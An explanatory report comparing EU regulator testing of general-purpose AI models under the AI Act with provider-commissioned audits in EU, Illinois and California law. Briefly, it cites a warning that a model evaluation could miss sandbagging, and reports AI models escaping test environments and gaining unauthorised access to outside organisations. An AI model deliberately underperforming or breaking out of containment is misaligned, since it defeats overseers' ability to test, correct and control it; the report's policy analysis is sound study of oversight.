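# Regulator-Performed Evaluation of AI Models and Mandated Private Audits Compared

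## Who can test a general-purpose AI model

Regulator-performed evaluation and mandated private audit are two ways for someone other than the developer to check whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe. In a regulator-performed evaluation, a public authority decides to test the model and controls the test, using its own staff or outside experts it appoints. In a mandated private audit, the law requires the company to hire, and normally pay for, an independent firm. The European Union uses private audits for the largest online platforms and regulator testing for the most advanced AI models, under different laws.

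### The models in question

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, including drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. Other companies can build it into their products, and one model may be used in hundreds of products whose makers had no part in training it. The company that develops the model and places it on the market is its provider.

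The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts heavier duties on providers whose models carry "systemic risk". Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), an analysis of the political deal behind the law, gives the negotiated definition. The risk must be specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", affect the EU market because of the models' reach, and pose a threat to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large that can spread at scale. Examples include major accidents, easier access to weapons, stronger cyberattacks and models that copy themselves or train other models.

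Since nobody can measure such a risk directly, the law uses a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. A machine performing a billion billion of these steps every second would need almost four months to reach that threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, and the authority can designate models below the threshold. Kutterer found two weaknesses in this scheme. First, the definitions depend on one another, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and systemic risks are the risks specific to those capabilities. Second, smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, so a threshold based on computing work will become less accurate over time.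 The authority then has to measure what a model can do. Testing therefore helps to determine which models fall under the stricter rules, even before anyone asks whether a model is safe.

### Evaluation and audit

Model evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. One well-known benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 fields, including mathematics, history and law, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, takes more skill. Testers try to make the model do things it should refuse to do, such as give instructions for a cyberattack, and they need a specialist in biological or chemical weapons to test for some dangers. Testers may see only the model's inputs and outputs (black-box testing),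 study its internal workings (white-box testing), or have a level of access in between (gray-box testing).

In an audit, an outside party checks a company's claims, practices or models against stated criteria. Suppose a provider has promised not to release any model that crosses a certain danger threshold. An auditor would ask for the risk-management file, find out who has the authority to stop a release, look for the emergency plan, and report whether the company's practice matches its promise. The auditor could do all this without querying the model. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, call this a governance audit. They distinguish it from the security audit, which examines whether intruders could access the company's software and data, and the model audit, which consists of evaluations of the kind just described.

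An audit may include model evaluation, and much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably. But an evaluation can be exploratory, with testers probing a model to see what they find, while an audit needs a criterion to judge the company against. Where there is no agreed limit yet on a model's capabilities, the auditor can check little more than the company's paperwork.

### Developing, collecting, judging

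Stein and colleagues divide any check of this sort into three steps. Someone develops the test, someone collects the evidence, and someone judges it.

A benchmark might test whether a model could help a person make a biological weapon. To develop it, the tester needs both biologists and people who know AI to decide which knowledge would make a difference to an attacker and to write or select questions that measure it. Engineers then prepare the data, connect the testing software to the model and run the questions, which often takes considerable effort. The last step is to judge the result, because a score of, say, 70 per cent has no consequence until somebody decides whether it is alarming, whether further tests are necessary and whether the provider must change something.

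One body can take all three steps, but often several share them. Stein and colleagues compared nine existing audit regimes, mostly American, and found that they divide the work quite differently. In aircraft safety, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public authority judges only the auditors. Cybersecurity at nuclear power plants falls in between. Public and private parties all contribute to the tests, the authority and the operator's own staff gather the evidence, and the authority judges it. The study did not measure which regime catches more faults. Because the division of work varies so much, readers learn very little from the claim that an AI model "passed an independent test" unless they know whose test it was, who ran it and who set the pass mark.

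### Four arrangements on one scale

The possible testers, ordered from most company control to most state control, are the provider itself, an outside auditor the provider must hire, experts the regulator appoints to test on its behalf, and the regulator's own staff. The table gives the typical form of each, though the details vary by law.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who decides what follows |
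|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider tests itself | Provider | Provider | Provider; others see what it publishes or must report | Provider, unless an authority steps in |
| The provider must hire an auditor | Provider, within legal rules on independence | Provider | Auditor and provider, then the authority, and the public where the law requires it | Provider answers the findings; the authority enforces |
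| The regulator appoints experts | Regulator | Public budget or a levy on the industry | Experts and regulator; provider as the procedure allows | Regulator |
| The regulator's staff test | Regulator | Public budget or a levy on the industry | Regulator; provider as the procedure allows | Regulator |

Who chooses and pays the tester affects what the tester stands to gain. A company's own testers know the product best and have full access to it, but they serve a private interest. An auditor selected by the company can bring in staff quickly but has a reason to be lenient, since the company will decide whether to hire the firm again. An expert selected by the regulator also hopes to be chosen again and so has a reason to do careful work, though public tendering is slow to adapt. Officials work under public scrutiny and can hold legal mandates and security clearances, but their budgets are inflexible,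 and governments tend to build up expertise only on subjects that the public cares about. Stein and colleagues drew these descriptions from the literature on auditing and call them idealised. They add that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest today, for example because they also do consulting work.

Some arrangements also fall between state and private testing. A law may let the provider choose its tester, but only from a list that the regulator has vetted. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ government testers, as a regulator would, but they test by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to take part.

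### Two European laws, two answers

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The AI Act has no such duty. Its Article 55 instead requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their own models, including through adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may also evaluate a model itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office can choose whether to evaluate a model, whereas platforms must be audited every year even if nobody suspects a problem.

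### How the AI Act came to have no audit duty

The omission arose during the negotiations. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it had narrow AI systems in mind and asked the suppliers of underlying models for little more than cooperation. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, days before the member states' governments settled their position in the Council. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so it had time to react. Kutterer recounts that Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 required the providers of "foundation models", the term then in use, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the involvement of independent experts.

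Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a common text in meetings called trilogues. At the trilogue on 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission suggested two tiers of duties, with evaluation or third-party audits for the upper tier. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) reports this third-hand, relaying a newsletter that quotes a press report. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, put the idea in writing on 17 October. Its note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contained two outside checks for "very capable" models. Before release, external red-testers vetted by the AI Office would look for vulnerabilities, and the Office would receive the results. After release, the Office would organise regular compliance controls by independent auditors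 or researchers.

Both checks differed somewhat from the platform audit. For red-teaming, the provider could hire vetted outside testers from a public register. The later controls were closer to the appointed-expert model, since the Office would define the audit procedures and organise the work. The presidency suggested that levies on the most capable models could pay for the extra staff.

Outside testing had support well beyond the Council. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called for vetted researchers to inspect models from outside, citing the Digital Services Act as the precedent. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* asked for mandatory internal and external testing. Some of industry gave outside testing limited support. In a counter-proposal dated 24 October 2023, Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, accepted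 vetted red-testers and independent auditors, but only for closed models. Providers that met the proposal's transparency requirements would have had no further obligations.

The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on foundation models, and later drafts gradually reduced the role of outside testers. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the presidency's 7 November draft provided for adversarial evaluation by "internal or qualified external red teams", so a company's own employees could do the testing. The same draft let the Commission demand access to a model for its investigations.

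The talks broke down three days later, at a technical meeting on 10 November, when several large member states, including France and Germany, asked for the whole approach to foundation models to be withdrawn and Parliament's representatives walked out. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* links the dispute to European start-ups such as the French company Mistral, which feared that the law would stifle them. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023) reports that France, Germany and Italy asked in a joint paper for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of "untested norms", and argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Their code would have required companies to publish technical data sheets on their models. Companies would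 have faced sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

Parliament still opposed self-regulation, but by this point it no longer demanded outside testers. In a November discussion paper, quoted in Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, it insisted on binding duties for models with systemic risk, among them "internal model assessment and testing (including red-teaming)."

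The presidency's next text, dated 28 November and also issued as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set out the basic structure of the final law. It dropped the vetted red-testers and the independent auditors. Providers would evaluate their own models, and external adversarial testing remained only as an item to describe in the technical documentation "where applicable". The draft instead empowered the authority to conduct "ex-post evaluations", using its own staff or appointed experts. The December 2023 deal kept this structure but limited the duty to evaluate to models with systemic risk. The authority's power became somewhat broader in the final law, as the November draft referred to remote access to the model, while Article 92 omits the word "ex-post" and extends to source code.

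The Council's 2023 papers give no reason for dropping the audit duty. The note of 28 November says only that the compromise takes account of the delegations' latest feedback and contains "very limited obligations".

Pressure from the three governments is the most obvious explanation, and the timing of the November text fits it. But their recorded objection was to binding rules on models of any kind, not to auditors in particular, and the presidency had already allowed internal red teams three days before the talks broke down (though the governments may have made their views known earlier in private). The immaturity of the science is another possible reason. The presidency wrote in October that the understanding of systemic risks was still evolving, but it used this point to argue for a voluntary code and kept the outside testers in the same note. It also argued in October for concentrating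 expertise in one European office, but it presented this alongside the audits and not as a reason to drop them.

Outside testing was most likely dropped as part of a general effort to reduce the burden on providers, and the Commission's power to evaluate most likely survived because it placed no burden on them until it was used. This is an inference. Neither of the two Council drafts argues that audits commissioned by providers work less well than tests run by a regulator, so the AI Act is poor evidence on which works better.

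## How the AI Office evaluates a model under Article 92

Article 92, the evaluation power that remained after the negotiations, is one step in a longer procedure. The AI Office can ask a provider for information (Article 91) and test the model (Article 92). The Commission can then call for changes to the model or for its withdrawal (Article 93) and fine the provider (Article 101). The detailed rules on testing and fining are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted under the AI Act on 20 July 2026. The rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

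All of these powers are discretionary, so the Office doesn't have to test a model, however capable it is and even if scientists issue a warning. In practice the Office starts with informal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient. A company could therefore release a very capable model and answer the Office's questions without the Office ever testing the model.

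### The request for information

According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, an Article 91 request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can ask for technical documentation and anything else it needs to check whether the provider has met its duties.

The Commission can send a simple request or issue a formal decision, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* also notes. The difference matters most for finished AI systems under the Office's supervision, because their makers may leave a simple request unanswered. According to Mondaq, the provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it ignores a request.

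### Two grounds for a test

The Office needs one of two grounds to evaluate a model. It may test any general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model in the upper tier, without first requesting information. Article 92 provides for such an investigation "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, so the Office can also act without an alert.

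A panel of independent experts issues qualified alerts, which are formal, reasoned warnings about a model. The European Commission appoints the members for renewable two-year terms under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. No member may work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. The panel has 60 members, the maximum allowed, and had held its first meeting by early August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

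An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 people on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, take other measures or close the alert without acting. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert no longer counts as complete, and the two weeks start only when the panel answers.

The panel has few means to investigate on its own. To obtain a provider's documents, the member in charge of a task needs the backing of a third of the panel, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Members can start work on an alert without being asked, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the Office has requested. An alert is therefore likely to rest on public evidence, members' own research, or documents the Office has agreed to obtain.

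### Consultation and dialogue

Before evaluating a model on either ground, the Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states. Article 92 gives the Board no veto and sets no deadline for its reply.

The Office may also choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests access. They discuss how the provider tested the model, which safeguards it uses and what else it has done to reduce systemic risks. This can help the Office decide what to test and what access to ask for, though the provider also learns that a test may follow.

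### The demand for access

The Commission demands access by a formal decision. The decision must state the reasons, the deadline, the fines for refusal and the technical means of access. It can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model responds and how many queries it can handle. Without these, a provider could formally comply while making a large test impractical.

The AI Act mentions access only through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the European Commission's more detailed implementing regulation, access may extend to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, and to the infrastructure that hosts it. Testers may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it,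 and they may receive every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission cannot demand all of this automatically, because the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. However, the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the work.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute explains why queries alone may not be enough. Uuk cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately performed below its ability without the testers noticing. Access to a model's internal workings gives testers a better chance of detecting this.

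The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A provider that could read the test questions might adapt the model to them or work out what the Office suspects.

### Who runs the test

The Office's own staff have a lead scientific adviser on testing, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. If the Commission appoints independent experts instead, it has three routes for choosing them:

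- It can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. From the replies it may draw up a standing list and later pick experts from that list without a further procedure.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can use a procurement procedure under the EU's general financial rules.

The Commission must assess whether an expert is independent of all providers, including those whose models are not under evaluation. It has to consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. For example, the Commission could still find a testing firm independent if it had worked for the model's provider eight months earlier. Every expert must also declare any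 interests, keep information confidential and maintain adequate security.

A provider can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations". The Commission may end the appointment on this basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the legal criteria, and even then it does not have to. The regulation does not suspend the test while the Commission considers the objection.

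### Measures, fines and the right to reply

After an evaluation, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risks it found. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, spoke of restricting a model only "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. A provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

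The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for obstructing an evaluation as well as for breaking the Act's rules, so refusing access carries the same maximum fine as a breach the evaluation might have revealed.

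To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to submit written observations of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes, and can ask for more time. It can also see the Commission's file, but normally only named outside lawyers and experts can see unredacted documents containing other parties' business secrets, and they may not pass them on to the provider. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step, even a request for information, restarts that period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a case is before the EU's Court of Justice.

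In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before any of these steps, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, one based on evidence that appears sufficient at first sight, and does not need to have tested the model. A provider might challenge this power in court because the Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act that authorise rules on evaluations and on fining proceedings, and interim measures precede such proceedings.

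### What changed after the draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final text gives them at least 21.

The rules on experts also became somewhat stricter. Uuk criticised the draft because it did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest, and the final text does. He compared the 12-month period with the practice of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But because there are so few qualified evaluators, he proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, with stricter limits on past ties after that. The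 Commission adopted neither the transitional period nor the later limits.

Uuk supported the broad access powers, the logging rule and the interim measures, and made seven requests, which the table compares with the final text.

| Request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules, public declarations of interest, and a 12-month ban on joining a provider after the test | Requires declarations, but not their publication; contains no ban |
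| Interim measures that clearly cover released models and remain possible after proceedings open | Allows them before proceedings open; does not mention released models |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain about the provider whose model they use | Has no specific rule |
| Grounds and procedure for periodic penalty payments, which build up until a provider complies | Mentions such payments but gives no grounds or procedure |
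| Published summaries of results, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Provides for neither |
| Test periods that match the complexity and risk of the model | Leaves the period to each access decision |
| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | Does not name the two versions, though employee-level access could cover both |

The arrangement is harder to judge because the Office has no duty to publish its evaluations. If it tests a model and finds nothing alarming, people outside may never learn that the test took place, how thorough it was or who did it.

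### An illustrative timeline

Suppose that the scientific panel sends a complete alert about a released model, and that the Office holds a structured dialogue and appoints panel members to run the test. The case might take about nine months:

| Step | Days | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office decides how to respond to the alert | 14 | 14 | Legal maximum |
| Board gives its view | 14 | 28 | Assumption |
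| Structured dialogue | 21 | 49 | Assumption; optional step |
| Commission appoints experts | 14 | 63 | Assumption |
| Commission demands access and provider opens the model | 14 | 77 | Assumption; the Commission sets the deadline |
| Experts test the model | 60 | 137 | Assumption |
| Commission opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings | 45 | 182 | Assumption |
| Provider submits observations | 21 | 203 | Legal minimum |
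| Commission decides on a fine | 60 | 263 | Assumption |

The law fixes only 35 of these 263 days. The Office could save 35 of the remaining days by skipping the dialogue and using its own staff. The Commission could also demand changes to the model before day 263, because it can use Article 93 before it opens fining proceedings. An evaluation on the compliance ground would probably take longer, since a request for information must come first. On 9 November 2026, 11 weeks after the Office sent its first requests, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Office was still analysing the replies.

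### Models that are not yet on the market

Some press accounts, including Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, claim that the Office can test models before release. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, expanding oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* likewise mentions access "before deployment". The Commission encouraged this reading in July 2026, when it announced that the Office would work with specialised evaluators to assess the most advanced models before they reach the EU market. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, technology companies dispute that the rules apply so early.

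The Act's text does not support a general power of this kind. Article 92 does not require providers to submit a model before release, observe a waiting period or obtain approval. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, although Hardwareluxx points out that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market.

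Article 92 is better read as letting the Office demand access to a model only after the provider has placed it on the EU market. Before then, the Office needs the provider's consent. The EU's cybersecurity agency obtained its restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model by negotiation. Two other provisions support a wider reading, though neither lets the Office demand access for a test. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Office may hear of a model well before its release. The Office can also use an interim measure to keep a model off the market, which makes most sense if the model is not yet on it. A model that causes harm in Europe while still in testing may be an exception, but lawyers contest this too (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

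### How the Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of receiving its powers, though sources disagree on the day. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office, gives 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the letters had already gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that she published the post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

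More than 30 companies received letters. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports Virkkunen as saying that about ten, those with the most advanced models, had to answer questions on safety, and about 20 had to answer questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies for copyright alone. The safety questions covered the security of the models, monitoring after release, and the providers' use of independent outside evaluators, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how such outside evaluations should work. In its first formal step, the Office therefore used its power partly to check on testing by others. Virkkunen has called the use of outside experts an obligation under the Act, but the wording of Article 55 does not go that far.

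The requests followed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked these incidents to requests sent to both companies, and some outlets referred to an investigation. But the subjects that Virkkunen named in October match those of the August letters, so the October reports were probably about the same requests.

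On 6 November, the Office followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she said a formal investigation was possible but did not announce one.

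By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92. The regulation does not require an announcement, so one could have begun in private, but the Office still appears to be preparing. In September the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The Office wants advice on how long the evaluators should stay, which internal records they should see, and how much a provider may delete from their reports before publication.

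## How audits commissioned by providers work in law

The AI Office can decide case by case whether to test a model, what to look for and whom to appoint. A law that has companies hire their own auditors must specify these points in advance, as well as what happens after a bad report. The EU's platform law does this in the most detail. The rules for AI models are newer and looser. They consist of a voluntary European code, an Illinois act whose audits start in 2028, two Californian laws about auditors, and an accord that six American companies signed in September 2026.

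### The yearly audit of online platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit. The Commission can designate a service as very large only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content, and whether it has kept any commitments made under the Act's codes of conduct.

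The company chooses its auditor, within limits. The audit firm needs proven expertise in risk management and the necessary technical skill. It must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any in the next 12. The company must change auditors after ten consecutive years. The fee may not depend on the audit's result, although the auditor still relies on the company for its next contract.

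During the audit, the company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor then writes a report with one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the report must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. The company has one month to respond with an implementation report. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and explains what it will do instead. Under Article 42, it sends both reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them, without confidential material, within three months of receiving the audit report.

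A negative opinion carries no penalty of its own. Suppose an auditor finds that a video platform never assessed how its recommendations affect children. The platform could promise an assessment in its implementation report and face no further action. The Commission could also open an investigation, using the audit as evidence, and fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if it finds that the platform broke the law.

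### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Many providers of general-purpose models have accepted outside evaluation through the Code of Practice, a voluntary code completed in July 2025. They can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, but doing so is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Code's text (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*).

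Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The provider selects the evaluators. They need expertise in the risk in question, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect the provider's confidential information. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission, a safeguard similar to the logging rule for the Commission's own tests.

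A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, as a smaller version of a fully assessed model might be. This exception applies if the new model creates no materially different risks, scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and has no known features that would make it more dangerous. The second is when the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

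The provider decides whether an exception applies but must justify the decision in its Model Report, the safety report that signatories send to the AI Office before placing a model on the market. The Model Report must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators and explain why the provider chose those evaluators.

The Code sets no pass mark for these tests. As Zacherl's reproduction shows, signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to go ahead with the model. If an outside evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, the provider might strengthen the safeguards, delay the release, or conclude that the risk is still acceptable. The evaluator cannot stop the release. The AI Office can question the provider's conclusion and, if the answer does not satisfy it, use its powers under Articles 91 to 93.

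### Why the European system is a mixture

The AI Act leaves providers free to choose who evaluates their models. One of its explanatory recitals mentions "internal or independent external testing". Signatories have narrowed this choice by accepting Appendix 3.5. Other providers, such as Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means". They could in principle rely on internal tests alone if they convinced the Commission that these were good enough.

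The difference may be smaller in practice. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes external evaluators' involvement as a "key element" of risk assessment, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b), although that provision does not mention them. A non-signatory has to persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate, so it has a reason to hire external evaluators anyway.

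The EU combines the two approaches. Private evaluators test models under contracts with providers, and the AI Office reads the results and can run its own test if it doubts them. A signatory that ignored Appendix 3.5 would weaken its claim to comply through the Code and would have to prove compliance another way, but it would not automatically break the Act.

### What the AI Office wants from evaluators

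The Code does not specify how much expertise an evaluator needs or how close its ties to the provider may be. To clarify this, the AI Office held an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on it on 21 October. The Office had selected 20 organisations with experience in evaluating general-purpose models and their systemic risks, and experts from 19 of them took part.

The Office proposed to score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence. Evaluators should know the particular risk, have the skills to test a model for it, and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

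According to the European Commission, participants responded positively but raised concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied in the report, but it describes its answers as current views that may change and refers to communicating "(parts of)" the system. The workshop set no binding standard, so a provider that hires an evaluator cannot yet be certain that the Office will accept the choice.

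### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that provide the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. They must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a provider first qualifies, whichever is later. The similar laws in California and New York require no such audit.

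According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor checks whether the provider complies with the act's rules on its "frontier AI framework". An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines this framework as the provider's documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using a model inside the company, among other subjects, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

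The provider writes this framework itself, which limits what the audit can achieve. If a company promises to have outside biologists test every new model and then skips a single test, its auditor should report a breach. A company that promises only to consider such tests could skip all of them and still keep to its framework, as long as it had considered them and the framework met the act's minimum requirements. This kind of audit is close to what Stein and colleagues call a governance audit.

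Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) nevertheless calls the change significant, because providers will have to show that their processes work as intended, not just describe them. It compares the new duty with the audits under the Digital Services Act.

According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must be independent, have appropriate experience, receive all necessary materials and follow the provider's security and confidentiality rules. The auditor may also have no financial interest in the provider, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. The provider has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

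Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large provider could face far larger fines under the AI Act. Such a provider may worry less about the fine than about the published report, which customers, investors and journalists can read.

A federal law could eventually replace part of this system. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must identify federal rules at least equivalent to its own, including on audits, so that providers can comply with those instead. DLA Piper describes one candidate, a bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act". Under this draft, large providers would hire auditing organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees.

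### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Two California laws that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one.

SB 813, whose full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop the application process and the criteria for designation, and decide when to suspend or end a designation. In setting the criteria, the agency must consider an organisation's methods for assessing risk, its technical staff and its independence. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The law gives the organisation no right of access to a model, so the two sides must agree on access in their contract.

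Under section 8898.4, SB 813 does not require any company to hire an auditing organisation or undergo an audit, although some descriptions make it sound like compulsory testing before release. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary. If someone claims in court that an AI model caused harm, an audit is relevant but does not settle the case.

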